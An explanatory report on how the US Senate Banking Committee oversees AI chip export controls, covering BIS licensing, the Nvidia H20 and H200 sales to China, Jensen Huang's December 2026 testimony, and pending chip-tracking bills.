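# The US Senate Banking Committee on AI Chip Export Controls and AI in Finance

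## Why does a banking committee oversee AI chip exports?

The United States Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (the Banking Committee) handles legislation on banks, money, housing and export controls. Its responsibility for export controls has made it one of the main places where Congress debates artificial intelligence (AI). Large AI models need thousands of specialized chips to train and run, and most of the best ones come from Nvidia, an American company. Since 2022 the federal government has restricted which of these chips may go to China, in order to slow the Chinese military's use of AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which oversees exports of "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses), writes and enforces the restrictions. The Banking Committee writes the law that governs BIS and questions its leaders. It also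 oversees the regulators of banks, securities markets and housing finance, so it influences how those industries use AI.

Rule XXV of the Senate's standing rules assigns bills to committees by subject. The Banking Committee's subjects, as reprinted in Vote Smart's *Legislative Committees*, include deposit insurance, monetary policy, price controls, "economic stabilization and defense production" and, as a separate item, export controls. The committee has six subcommittees. One handles securities and insurance, and the Subcommittee on National Security and International Trade and Finance handles export controls. The committee's list of subcommittee duties still calls BIS the Bureau of Export Administration, a name the agency dropped in 2002.

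The Senate Banking Committee oversees AI chip exports because export controls were partly a question of supply and inflation in the 1940s. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a study for Congress's research service, traces the modern system to the years after the Second World War. Europe and East Asia were in ruins and bidding for American goods, and Congress kept its wartime export controls partly to stop that demand from driving up prices at home. The committee's predecessor, the Committee on Banking and Currency, wrote the Senate report on the bill that became the Export Control Act of 1949. The act also named foreign policy and national security as reasons for controls. Security later became the dominant reason, but the committee kept jurisdiction over export controls.

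In the House of Representatives, the Foreign Affairs Committee oversees export controls, while the Financial Services Committee oversees banks and the Defense Production Act. A chip export bill therefore has to pass through the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which otherwise share little business. A report by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) called BIS's licensing system a "fossilized" bureaucracy and urged BIS officials to regulate businesses rather than speak for them.

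Tim Scott, a Republican from South Carolina, chairs the Banking Committee, where Republicans hold 13 seats and Democrats 11. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts is the ranking member, or senior Democrat. Both describe chip exports as a security problem but blame different people. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified on December 3, 2026, Scott opened by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren asked how Huang had profited by putting the country at risk and "why our government let him do that."

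### The law, and one sale under it

The chip rules rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of the defense policy law for fiscal 2019. Unlike its predecessor, which lapsed repeatedly, ECRA has no expiration date. Fergusson and colleagues note that, apart from one ten-month renewal, presidents used emergency powers to keep export controls in force from 1994 to 2018. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and ECRA delegates a large part of that power to the president, who exercises it mostly through the Commerce Department and BIS.

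BIS has broad delegated authority. It writes the Export Administration Regulations, decides who needs a license, and enforces the rules. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* lets it issue subpoenas, search and seize goods, run undercover operations and make arrests. The next section of the code exempts most of this work from the ordinary laws on public comment and court review, so BIS can change a chip rule without first seeking industry comment. It must give the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advance notice of any proposed change, with an explanation, but it doesn't need their approval.

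Suppose Nvidia wants to sell a batch of its H200 chips, a powerful model though not its most advanced, to a cloud company in Shanghai. It first classifies the chips using BIS's Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a code, a description and a reason for control. Advanced AI chips fall under code 3A090, which is based largely on how much computing a chip can do. Whether Nvidia needs a license depends on the code, the destination, the buyer and the use. A product that isn't on the list can still need a license if it is going to a military user or a weapons program.

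A buyer's identity matters most when the buyer is on the Entity List. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, describes this as a list of parties that the government reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy. An American supplier needs a license to send a listed party the goods its listing covers, which can include ordinary goods.

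If the Shanghai sale needs a license, Nvidia applies to BIS. The bureau has nine days to take a first step, such as asking for more information or referring the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and must give a legal basis for recommending denial. BIS treats a department that misses the deadline as having no objection. Questions to the applicant can pause these deadlines, so real cases may take longer.

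Disagreements go to an Operating Committee of officials from the departments. Its chair, selected by the Commerce Secretary, considers the recommendations and decides within 14 days. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, and a presidential appointee must bring the appeal. The panel decides by vote. Further appeals go to a board of cabinet secretaries, which also votes, and then to the president. All stages before the president's must finish within 90 days of the application's registration, but the president has no deadline.

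This procedure favors Commerce because its official decides first, and a department with doubts about the sale must find a political appointee willing to contest the decision within the week. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired House Foreign Affairs, argued that the short deadlines shut out the security agencies and recommended that the Operating Committee decide by majority vote, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*. The counterargument is that exporters need an answer in reasonable time, and every extra veto makes a refusal or long delay more likely for harmless sales too.

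BIS then approves the license, denies it, or returns the application without action. Approvals often carry conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips. Reviewing agencies told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that these conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms. GAO also found that the other departments lacked ready access to all the relevant information, which BIS keeps in several classified and unclassified systems. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations to fix both problems.

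After shipment, BIS can send officers to check that the chips are where the buyer said they would be. These checks are meant to catch diversion, in which a chip moves to a forbidden buyer or country after a sale that looked lawful. A criminal violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil penalty can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so an illegal sale worth $50 million could cost the seller $100 million.

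Staffing limits how much of this work BIS can do well. According to GAO, its enforcement arm grew from 171 to 247 positions between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while the arm that reviews licenses and writes rules went from 217 to 218. Over the same period, the United States added sweeping export controls on Russia and a growing number on China.

### Sanctions, investment and the Defense Production Act

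Export controls are one of several economic restrictions under the committee's jurisdiction, and the government often uses more than one on the same target. In October 2019, BIS put Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, and SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, on the Entity List, citing their role in the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The listing restricted what American suppliers could ship to them but did not stop American funds from buying their shares. In 2021, the Treasury Department separately placed both on a list of companies whose securities Americans may not buy. Sanctions of this kind work through banks, brokers and investors, so the committee's financial expertise bears directly on foreign policy.

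The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury Secretary, reviews investment coming into the country. If a Chinese company barred by export controls from buying Nvidia's chips tried to buy an American chip designer instead, CFIUS could review the deal and the president could block it. Congress overhauled CFIUS's powers in the same 2018 defense law that contained ECRA. The Banking Committee considered export controls, investment security and the Defense Production Act together in a July 2024 hearing, *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security*, and the Defense Production Act. *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2024), the testimony given there by BIS's assistant secretary for export administration, puts China's military modernization first among the bureau's concerns.

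The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains the act's three working parts. Title I lets the president make companies put government contracts first, Title III pays for new production with loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII contains definitions and other powers. One of these lets the government demand information from industry, and Commerce had long used it to survey suppliers of military goods.

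President Biden used this power under the Act in an executive order of October 30, 2023. The order required companies developing the most powerful AI models to report to the government on their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. It initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. In September 2024, BIS proposed a regulation to make the reports routine.

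Republicans objected that Congress had written the Act to secure supplies in an emergency, and that Biden was stretching it to supervise software developers. They also thought the reporting would burden American companies competing with China. Supporters answered that the government was only asking questions, that the Act plainly allowed this, and that the government could not judge a security risk it knew nothing about. The legal dispute was never settled. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finished its regulation.

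Unlike ECRA, most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has recently renewed it for short periods. The Act's powers ran out on September 30, 2025. A law passed that November extended them to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), which also notes that the CFIUS provisions do not expire. Scott and Warren then wrote a renewal together, and the annual defense bill included it that December, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* (2025). By August 2026 the deadline was September 30, 2026. A stopgap spending law extended it to December 11, 2026, as shown in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Senate passed the stopgap 90–6 and the House 370–48, GovCon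 Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported, and Trump signed it in early September.

On April 15, 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a longer renewal, which would extend the Act to September 2031 and limit the use of Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. That limit would not affect the information-gathering power in Title VII that Biden used for AI. As of August 13, 2026, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

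### What the committee can do

Hearings are the committee's most visible tool. A witness who comes voluntarily can decline to return, so the committee can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that the committee has authorized one for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear on December 17, 2026.

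The confirmation process gives the committee influence over BIS officials before they take office. The nominee to head BIS appears before the Banking Committee and then needs Senate approval. Alan Estevez, Biden's nominee, had his hearing in September 2021, and the Senate confirmed him by voice vote in March 2022. Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's nominee, was confirmed much faster but with more opposition. He testified in February 2025 and was confirmed on March 13 by 54 votes to 45. A nominee's promises at the hearing are not legally binding, but senators can hold him to them when he testifies again. Estevez returned in July 2022 as the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Export Controls* (2022), an oversight hearing on BIS.

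Warren used a less familiar tool on July 23, 2026, when she wrote to Kessler demanding documents about a gap in the controls on chip factories abroad. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) presents the letter as a demand under ECRA and quotes 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h)(2)(B). That provision requires BIS to give a committee with jurisdiction any information it has obtained under the export regulations, including license applications, if the committee's chair or ranking member asks for it.

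The words "or ranking member" give Warren, as the senior member of the minority party, access to license applications and decisions without Scott's consent or a committee vote. Almost nobody else can see them, since the same section shields them from public-records requests unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest.

Warren's right to the information has limits. The clause covers information that BIS has "obtained", which fits a company's license application better than an internal policy memo, so the two sides could dispute which documents it covers. Members may not disclose material that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Warren can therefore get the files on her own but needs Republican votes to publish the confidential parts. The clause also sets no deadline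 or penalty for refusal, and Warren herself chose the August 7 date in the letter.

None of these tools lets the committee approve or block a particular sale. For major arms sales, the law on weapons exports requires the president to notify Congress in advance, and Congress can vote to disapprove. ECRA contains no such step for dual-use goods. If BIS licenses the shipment to Shanghai, senators can ask for the application and summon the officials who approved it, but the chips can leave in the meantime. To stop such sales, the committee has to get the law changed, which takes a majority in both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

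## How has the committee overseen chip sales to China?

The committee has followed chip sales to China mainly through letters and hearings, usually after BIS had made a decision. At first, members mostly argued about which chips to restrict. From 2025, they increasingly asked whether the administration was enforcing its own rules, and in December 2026 they publicly asked Nvidia's chief executive the same question.

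### The first controls and Huawei's chip

BIS issued the first broad controls on October 7, 2022. A chip needed a license for China if it exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. That speed is important because training a large AI model spreads the work over thousands of chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard chips for this work, exceeded both limits. The rules also restricted chipmaking equipment and the help Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories.

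Chips were restricted only if they exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the connection alone. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which did AI calculations about as fast as the restricted models but exchanged data more slowly.

The committee took up the new controls on February 28, 2023, when Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, was chairman. Kendler testified with BIS's head of enforcement, Matthew Axelrod, and a Treasury official. The hearing came a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and covered sanctions on Russia as well as technology exports to China.

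Six months later, the Chinese company Huawei, which had been on the Entity List since 2019, released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Outside engineers took the phone apart and concluded that SMIC had used a 7-nanometer process (smaller numbers generally mean more advanced chips). The 2022 rules had aimed to hold Chinese factories above 14 nanometers. House Republicans urged BIS to cut off both companies completely. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told Congress she had no evidence that China could make such chips in large numbers. The two positions are compatible, since SMIC's reliance on foreign equipment was a reason to tighten the equipment rules, and if its output was small, Nvidia's chips were still worth withholding.

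On October 17, 2023, BIS dropped the limit on connection speed and adopted a test based mainly on a score, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license, and the threshold is lower for chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area. The H800 scores about 15,800, so it now needed a license. BIS also extended the requirement to more than 40 other countries to make resale harder. It applied the requirement to sales to companies headquartered in China as well, even at their offices abroad.

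Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400. But its very fast memory makes it better at running finished models than the score suggests.

### DeepSeek, the Gulf and the H20

The Biden administration issued the "diffusion" rule, which set worldwide limits on chip exports, a week before leaving office in January 2025. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while China and Russia remained blocked. Most other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import, partly to stop Chinese companies from buying through them. That April, Republican senators, including committee members Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule. They argued that it would push capped countries toward Chinese suppliers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind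 the rule and not enforce it. Warren complained in a letter to Lutnick and Kessler, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that BIS had not issued a replacement as of July 29, 2026.

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model close to the best American ones of the time. It had trained the underlying system on about 2,000 H800 chips. Critics of the export controls said China had caught up despite them. Supporters replied that the H800 existed because of the loophole in the 2022 rules, which BIS had taken a year to close. At his confirmation hearing that month, Lutnick told senators that DeepSeek had found ways around the controls and promised to be tough. Warren and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to him urging tighter controls.

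In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement effectively banned those sales, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell there.

In May, Trump toured the Persian Gulf and announced AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), including a huge data center campus in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42. Administration officials argued that the Gulf would build with Huawei's technology if it couldn't get Nvidia's. The risk for export controls is that buyers in a friendly country could resell or rent the chips to Chinese companies. Warren also raised a conflict of interest. In a July 2026 letter, she objected that BIS had since given G42 license-free access to advanced chips, after Emirati officials and entities invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency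 ventures.

Meanwhile, Huang was lobbying to reopen the Chinese market. On July 11, 2025, Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican on the committee, urged him not to undermine US restrictions during his upcoming trip to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Ask Nvidia CEO to Uphold US Export Controls During China Trip* (2025). Within days, Nvidia announced that the administration would license the H20 after all. In August, the company agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

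Senate Democrats including Warren asked Trump to reverse course, arguing that he was selling a security decision. The arrangement also raised legal problems, because ECRA forbids charging a fee for considering a license application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. China's government then discouraged its companies from buying the H20, so Nvidia sold far fewer of the chips than it had hoped.

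The same month, *Letter to Committee Chairs Convene Nvidia Chip Diversion Hearing* (2025), published by Punchbowl News, asked Scott and two House chairmen to examine large-scale chip smuggling to China and Nvidia's efforts to prevent it. Scott's committee held its hearing with Huang sixteen months later.

### The H200 decision

Huang met Trump on December 3, 2025, and then met the committee's Republicans behind closed doors, Fortune (2025) reported. The administration was considering whether to let China buy the H200. Huang said "We have no clue" when asked whether Beijing would allow its companies to buy the chip, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

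John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the committee, said Huang was not the person to ask for "objective advice" on selling to China, Brown reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*. Warren accused Huang of lobbying Republicans in secret and called for public testimony.

Five days after the meetings, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would take 25% of the proceeds. Trump called the payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The label matters because the government is allowed to tax imports. The chips are made in Taiwan, so if they pass through the United States on their way to China, the government can collect the money.

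BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. It now reviews license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, where it previously presumed it would refuse them. A seller must show that American customers have enough supply, and it may send China no more than half as many of the chips as it sells in the United States. An independent laboratory must also test the chips. On BIS's measure of processing power, the H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20 and more than three times the 2023 limit.

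Supporters of these sales say they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and pay for Nvidia's research, while the newer Blackwell chips stay off limits. Opponents answer that China is short of computing power and that its military can use whatever its companies buy. The 25% payment is a further problem because the government now earns money from sales that BIS is supposed to judge on security grounds.

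Warren invited Huang to testify on June 11, 2026, at a committee hearing on AI. He declined, and she replied that "the American people deserve answers in a public forum," according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026). The committee heard from David Feith, a former National Security Council official under Trump, who described export controls as important to preserving American advantages in technology, the economy and security in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026).

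### Can BIS enforce the rules?

Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal 2025 and $235 million for fiscal 2026. The agency has fewer than 500 enforcement and licensing positions to oversee exports ranging from machine tools to AI chips.

In her July 2026 letter, Warren argued that BIS was getting slower and less active. It took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. It processed about 30,500 applications, a fifth below its 2019–2023 average. She also cited a loss of roughly 20% of staff, but that figure covers the whole Commerce Department, and she asked BIS how many of its own employees had left.

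Slow licensing can delay dangerous exports as well as harmless ones, so it doesn't necessarily help China. Warren's letter cites reports that Kessler was personally reviewing large numbers of documents. Her evidence on the Entity List is more worrying for the chip controls. She wrote that BIS had added no one to the list since October 9, 2025, compared with 465 entries in 2023. She cited a Reuters report that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek. Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in late October 2025 and agreed to a trade truce, which gave the administration a diplomatic reason to avoid new listings.

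In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people linked to Supermicro, including a co-founder. Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors allege that the three conspired to use shell companies and overseas fronts to send China about $510 million worth of servers, more than twice BIS's annual budget.

Banks and Warren responded on March 24 with a letter to Lutnick. The Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Banks and Warren Urge Commerce Secretary Lutnick to Suspend or Reconsider* (2026) says they asked BIS to pause and review every active license for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore. They reminded Lutnick that Huang had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." They argued that if Nvidia could not stop customers elsewhere from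 diverting chips to China, it was unlikely to control how buyers inside China used them.

That argument is persuasive for the H200 licenses, which depend on knowing who the buyer is and what it will do with the chips. But a pause covering all of Southeast Asia would also have stopped many lawful sales, and the suspects in the alleged scheme worked with a server maker, one step down the supply chain from Nvidia.

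Another weakness in the controls involved Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, can buy chips as a Malaysian business. The October 2023 rule was meant to prevent this by basing controls on where the parent company is headquartered, but a gap remained in how they applied to subsidiaries. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance to address the gap, though this couldn't recover chips that had already shipped. In her July letter, Warren cited reporting that Beijing may have gained access to thousands of high-end American chips because of an oversight.

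The Entity List has a similar problem, since a listed company can buy through a business it owns. In September 2025, BIS issued an "Affiliates Rule" that automatically extended the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. That November, it suspended the rule for a year as part of the truce with China.

### Huang's testimony

By the time Huang testified on December 3, 2026, the questions about smuggling extended to his affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large quantities of Nvidia's chips. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of having ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's Huang had resigned as chief executive and returned to the job in November. The relationship mattered to the inquiry because it might have led Nvidia to favor Megaspeed or made it less willing to investigate the company. He testified that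 he had not believed she was a spy, had never given her confidential information, and had received no warning about her from the government.

House members had already questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours that week. The Senate committee then made him the only witness at a public hearing, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, which lasted more than three hours. Scott told him to preserve all of Nvidia's records on the matter and asked whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. Huang replied that he now believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Mollman and Feldman reported. He said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold chips to computer makers and those companies had sold finished systems to data centers and cloud providers.

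This was a large change from his 2025 statement that there was no evidence of diversion, but he did not accept that Nvidia had broken the law. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), says he believes the company never sold restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China." This covers only what Nvidia believed, and BIS's regulations define knowledge more broadly. A seller can be liable if it was aware of a high probability of diversion, and BIS can infer that awareness if the seller deliberately failed to look.

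Megaspeed is the main test of this defense. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, described it as an obscure offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and said it had grown rapidly after the October 2023 rule. He cited a Bloomberg report that it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Warren brought up Huang's earlier claim that Nvidia had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. She said he must have "counted with his eyes closed," since the chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai, according to Decoding Fox News's transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing* (2026).

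Huang said Nvidia's staff had visited Megaspeed's data centers, compared the chips there with the company's shipping records, and found no evidence of diversion. When Van Hollen asked about Megaspeed's affiliates, Huang answered, "We don't know all of them today," according to Decoding Fox News's transcript, and added that Nvidia was learning about them from the press. He also said Nvidia could not yet draw any conclusions about reports of Blackwell chips in China. Nvidia's count therefore leaves out companies that could have received chips through Megaspeed's network. It also cannot show who was using the chips in Singapore. Scott had complained in his opening statement that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Southeast Asia.

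Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pressed Huang on companies that rent out computing power, including to customers linked to China's military. Huang said that identifying the final users was hard because "they're not my customers." Kim also said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had told House investigators the day before that he had direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before they came out. Kim said Teter had also shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance.

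Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked why Huang supported any chip sales to China when he accepted that Beijing was a threat. Huang said American companies should be able to sell older products abroad if the government permits it. Britt called that position "totally unacceptable" and blamed his mistakes on arrogance. Her objection applies to Trump's H200 decision as much as to Nvidia, because the government permitted those sales. Ricketts focused on what Huang had told Nvidia's board about his relationships. "I don't believe a single word that you say," he told Huang, and called for subpoenas of the board members.

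Huang said Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, as well as a board committee on national security and export controls. The company has also deployed Fleet Intelligence, software meant to verify the identity and location of chips after they leave its immediate customers. Huang conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it. This is a serious weakness because smugglers have the strongest reason to refuse.

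On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. How much this clears them depends on how thoroughly the government has investigated. When Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, he said "Not that I recall," according to CBS News. He also said that, to his knowledge, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records. During the hearing, Trump wrote that the federal investigation of Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise" and that Huang should be free to continue his work if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

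### The Lutnick subpoena

Lutnick's department could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, reported that some administration officials had come to believe he was delaying action. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that his department and others had agreed to list the company, but that Commerce "has the pen." Lotz and Pantazi also reported that Lutnick had received a highly classified memo warning about Huang's relationship, which raises the question of how his department weighed it when clearing chip sales.

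Scott negotiated repeatedly with Lutnick over his testimony. On December 2, after subpoena threats and White House involvement, Lutnick agreed to testify in public on December 17. The next day, after senators finished questioning Huang, Tillis moved to authorize a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to appear. Tillis complained that Lutnick had indicated in about the past day that he would not come, and said this had led to "two more holds for Commerce positions." A hold is a senator's objection that delays a nominee's confirmation.

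Scott read the motion aloud, and the committee approved it by voice vote. Lotz and Pantazi heard no opposition, but a voice vote leaves no record of how each senator voted. The motion lets Scott issue the subpoena without another vote if Lutnick doesn't appear. Lutnick had already answered on X that day, "I will be at the public hearing on the 17th."

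## What would the committee members' chip bills do?

ECRA leaves nearly every decision about chip exports to the administration, and BIS can loosen rules as easily as tighten them. Since 2025, members of the Banking Committee have tried to write some of those decisions into law. By early December 2026, three bills on chip sales, chip tracking and chipmaking equipment were close to being added to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. Senators often attach unrelated bills to the NDAA because it nearly always passes.

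### Two earlier attempts

Banks's GAIN AI Act would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. The version in the Congressional Record (2025) would have made it US policy to refuse licenses for chips scoring 4,800 or more on BIS's measure of processing power, the threshold BIS set in October 2023. It would also have barred exports of weaker chips to China and other "countries of concern" while American customers were still waiting for the same product.

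Microsoft, a major buyer of AI chips, supported the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*. Supporters argued that every advanced chip sold abroad was one that American researchers could not use. A legal analysis on Mondaq reports that opponents played down the risk of a domestic shortage and warned that strict controls would push foreign buyers toward America's rivals.

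In October 2025, the Senate voted 77–20 to pass its defense bill, which included GAIN AI. The House bill had no similar provision. Negotiators dropped the measure that December after reported White House resistance, according to an article from The Hill reposted by Spiegelstuff (2025). The supply test in the January 2026 rule on the H200 still includes part of the idea.

Ricketts and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act on December 4, 2025. For 30 months, it would have made Commerce deny licenses to export AI chips to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea if the chips were more powerful than those it already allowed there. After that, Commerce would have had to brief Congress a month before changing the limits. Four days after they introduced the bill, Trump announced the H200 sales, which it would have blocked.

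### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) includes both ideas. Banks introduced it on April 30, 2026, with committee members Warren, Ricketts and Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, and with Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, who are not on the committee. It covers sales to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State could add other countries under a US arms embargo.

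The bill sorts data center chips into two classes. "Covered" chips would need a license. They include any chip that scores 4,800 or more and any chip with very fast memory or connections, so the H20 would count despite its low score. "Restricted" chips, which score 21,000 or more or pack unusually high computing power into a small area, could not go to these countries at all. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000, while the H200 scores about 15,800, which is below the 21,000 threshold.

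Data center chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026 would be restricted at a stricter threshold, a score of 4,800. The lower threshold is meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the rules, as it did with the H800 and the H20. But a new chip weaker than the H200 could then be banned while the H200 remained eligible for a license.

Before approving a license for a covered chip, BIS would have to send the application to the Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee and then wait 30 days, or 60 in late summer. BIS would also have to name the final user and certify that the sale would not help a foreign military or intelligence service or cause a shortage for American buyers. ECRA does not currently require BIS to notify Congress or wait.

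The introduced bill contains no special procedure for Congress to block licenses during the waiting period, although *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the period as a chance to do so. Members who objected to a license would have 30 days to persuade the administration or pass a new law, and Congress rarely passes laws that quickly.

The introduced bill is also tougher than the January rule on the H200. It would cancel existing licenses for covered chips and ban new licenses until two weeks after Commerce gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy." The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so delays at Commerce could extend the ban indefinitely. The prohibition on restricted chips has no end date either, although BIS could revise the thresholds starting two years after Congress received the strategy.

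The bill would let an American company that qualifies as a "trusted United States person" ship covered chips to its own data centers in most other countries without a license. The company would have to keep at least half its computing power in the United States, check its customers' identities and undergo annual audits. Owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company.

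The version in the Senate's NDAA is milder. Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says it would write Trump's existing policy into law, with an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips. Before licensing weaker chips, Commerce would have to certify that the sale would not let unauthorized parties use them remotely. A news report reposted as Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) says negotiators had shortened the ban from two years.

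The text House and Senate leaders negotiated later in the year keeps the 18 months, according to Faisal, and addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican on the committee, backed the remote-access language. In 2025 he and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had tried to add the Remote Access Security Act to the defense bill, according to Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*. That act would amend ECRA to let BIS control remote access to chips as well as their shipment.

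### Tracking chips after export

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Cotton introduced on May 8, 2025, deals with smuggling. Within 180 days, Commerce would have to require that advanced AI chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported to any foreign country, including allies. License holders would have to report credible information that a chip had moved, reached the wrong user or been tampered with. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The bill has no expiration date.

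One method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,500 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometers of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

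A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so they can't easily make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Malaysia. They would have to extract the secret key and use it on a device near the server. Chips that haven't been smuggled can also fail the test, because a slow network makes a chip look farther away than it is and an unplugged chip doesn't reply. Getting no reply is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

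The test also can't show who is using the chip or for what purpose. A Malaysian data center could pass every check while renting all its computing power to the Chinese military. Physical inspections, such as Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips, have the same weakness.

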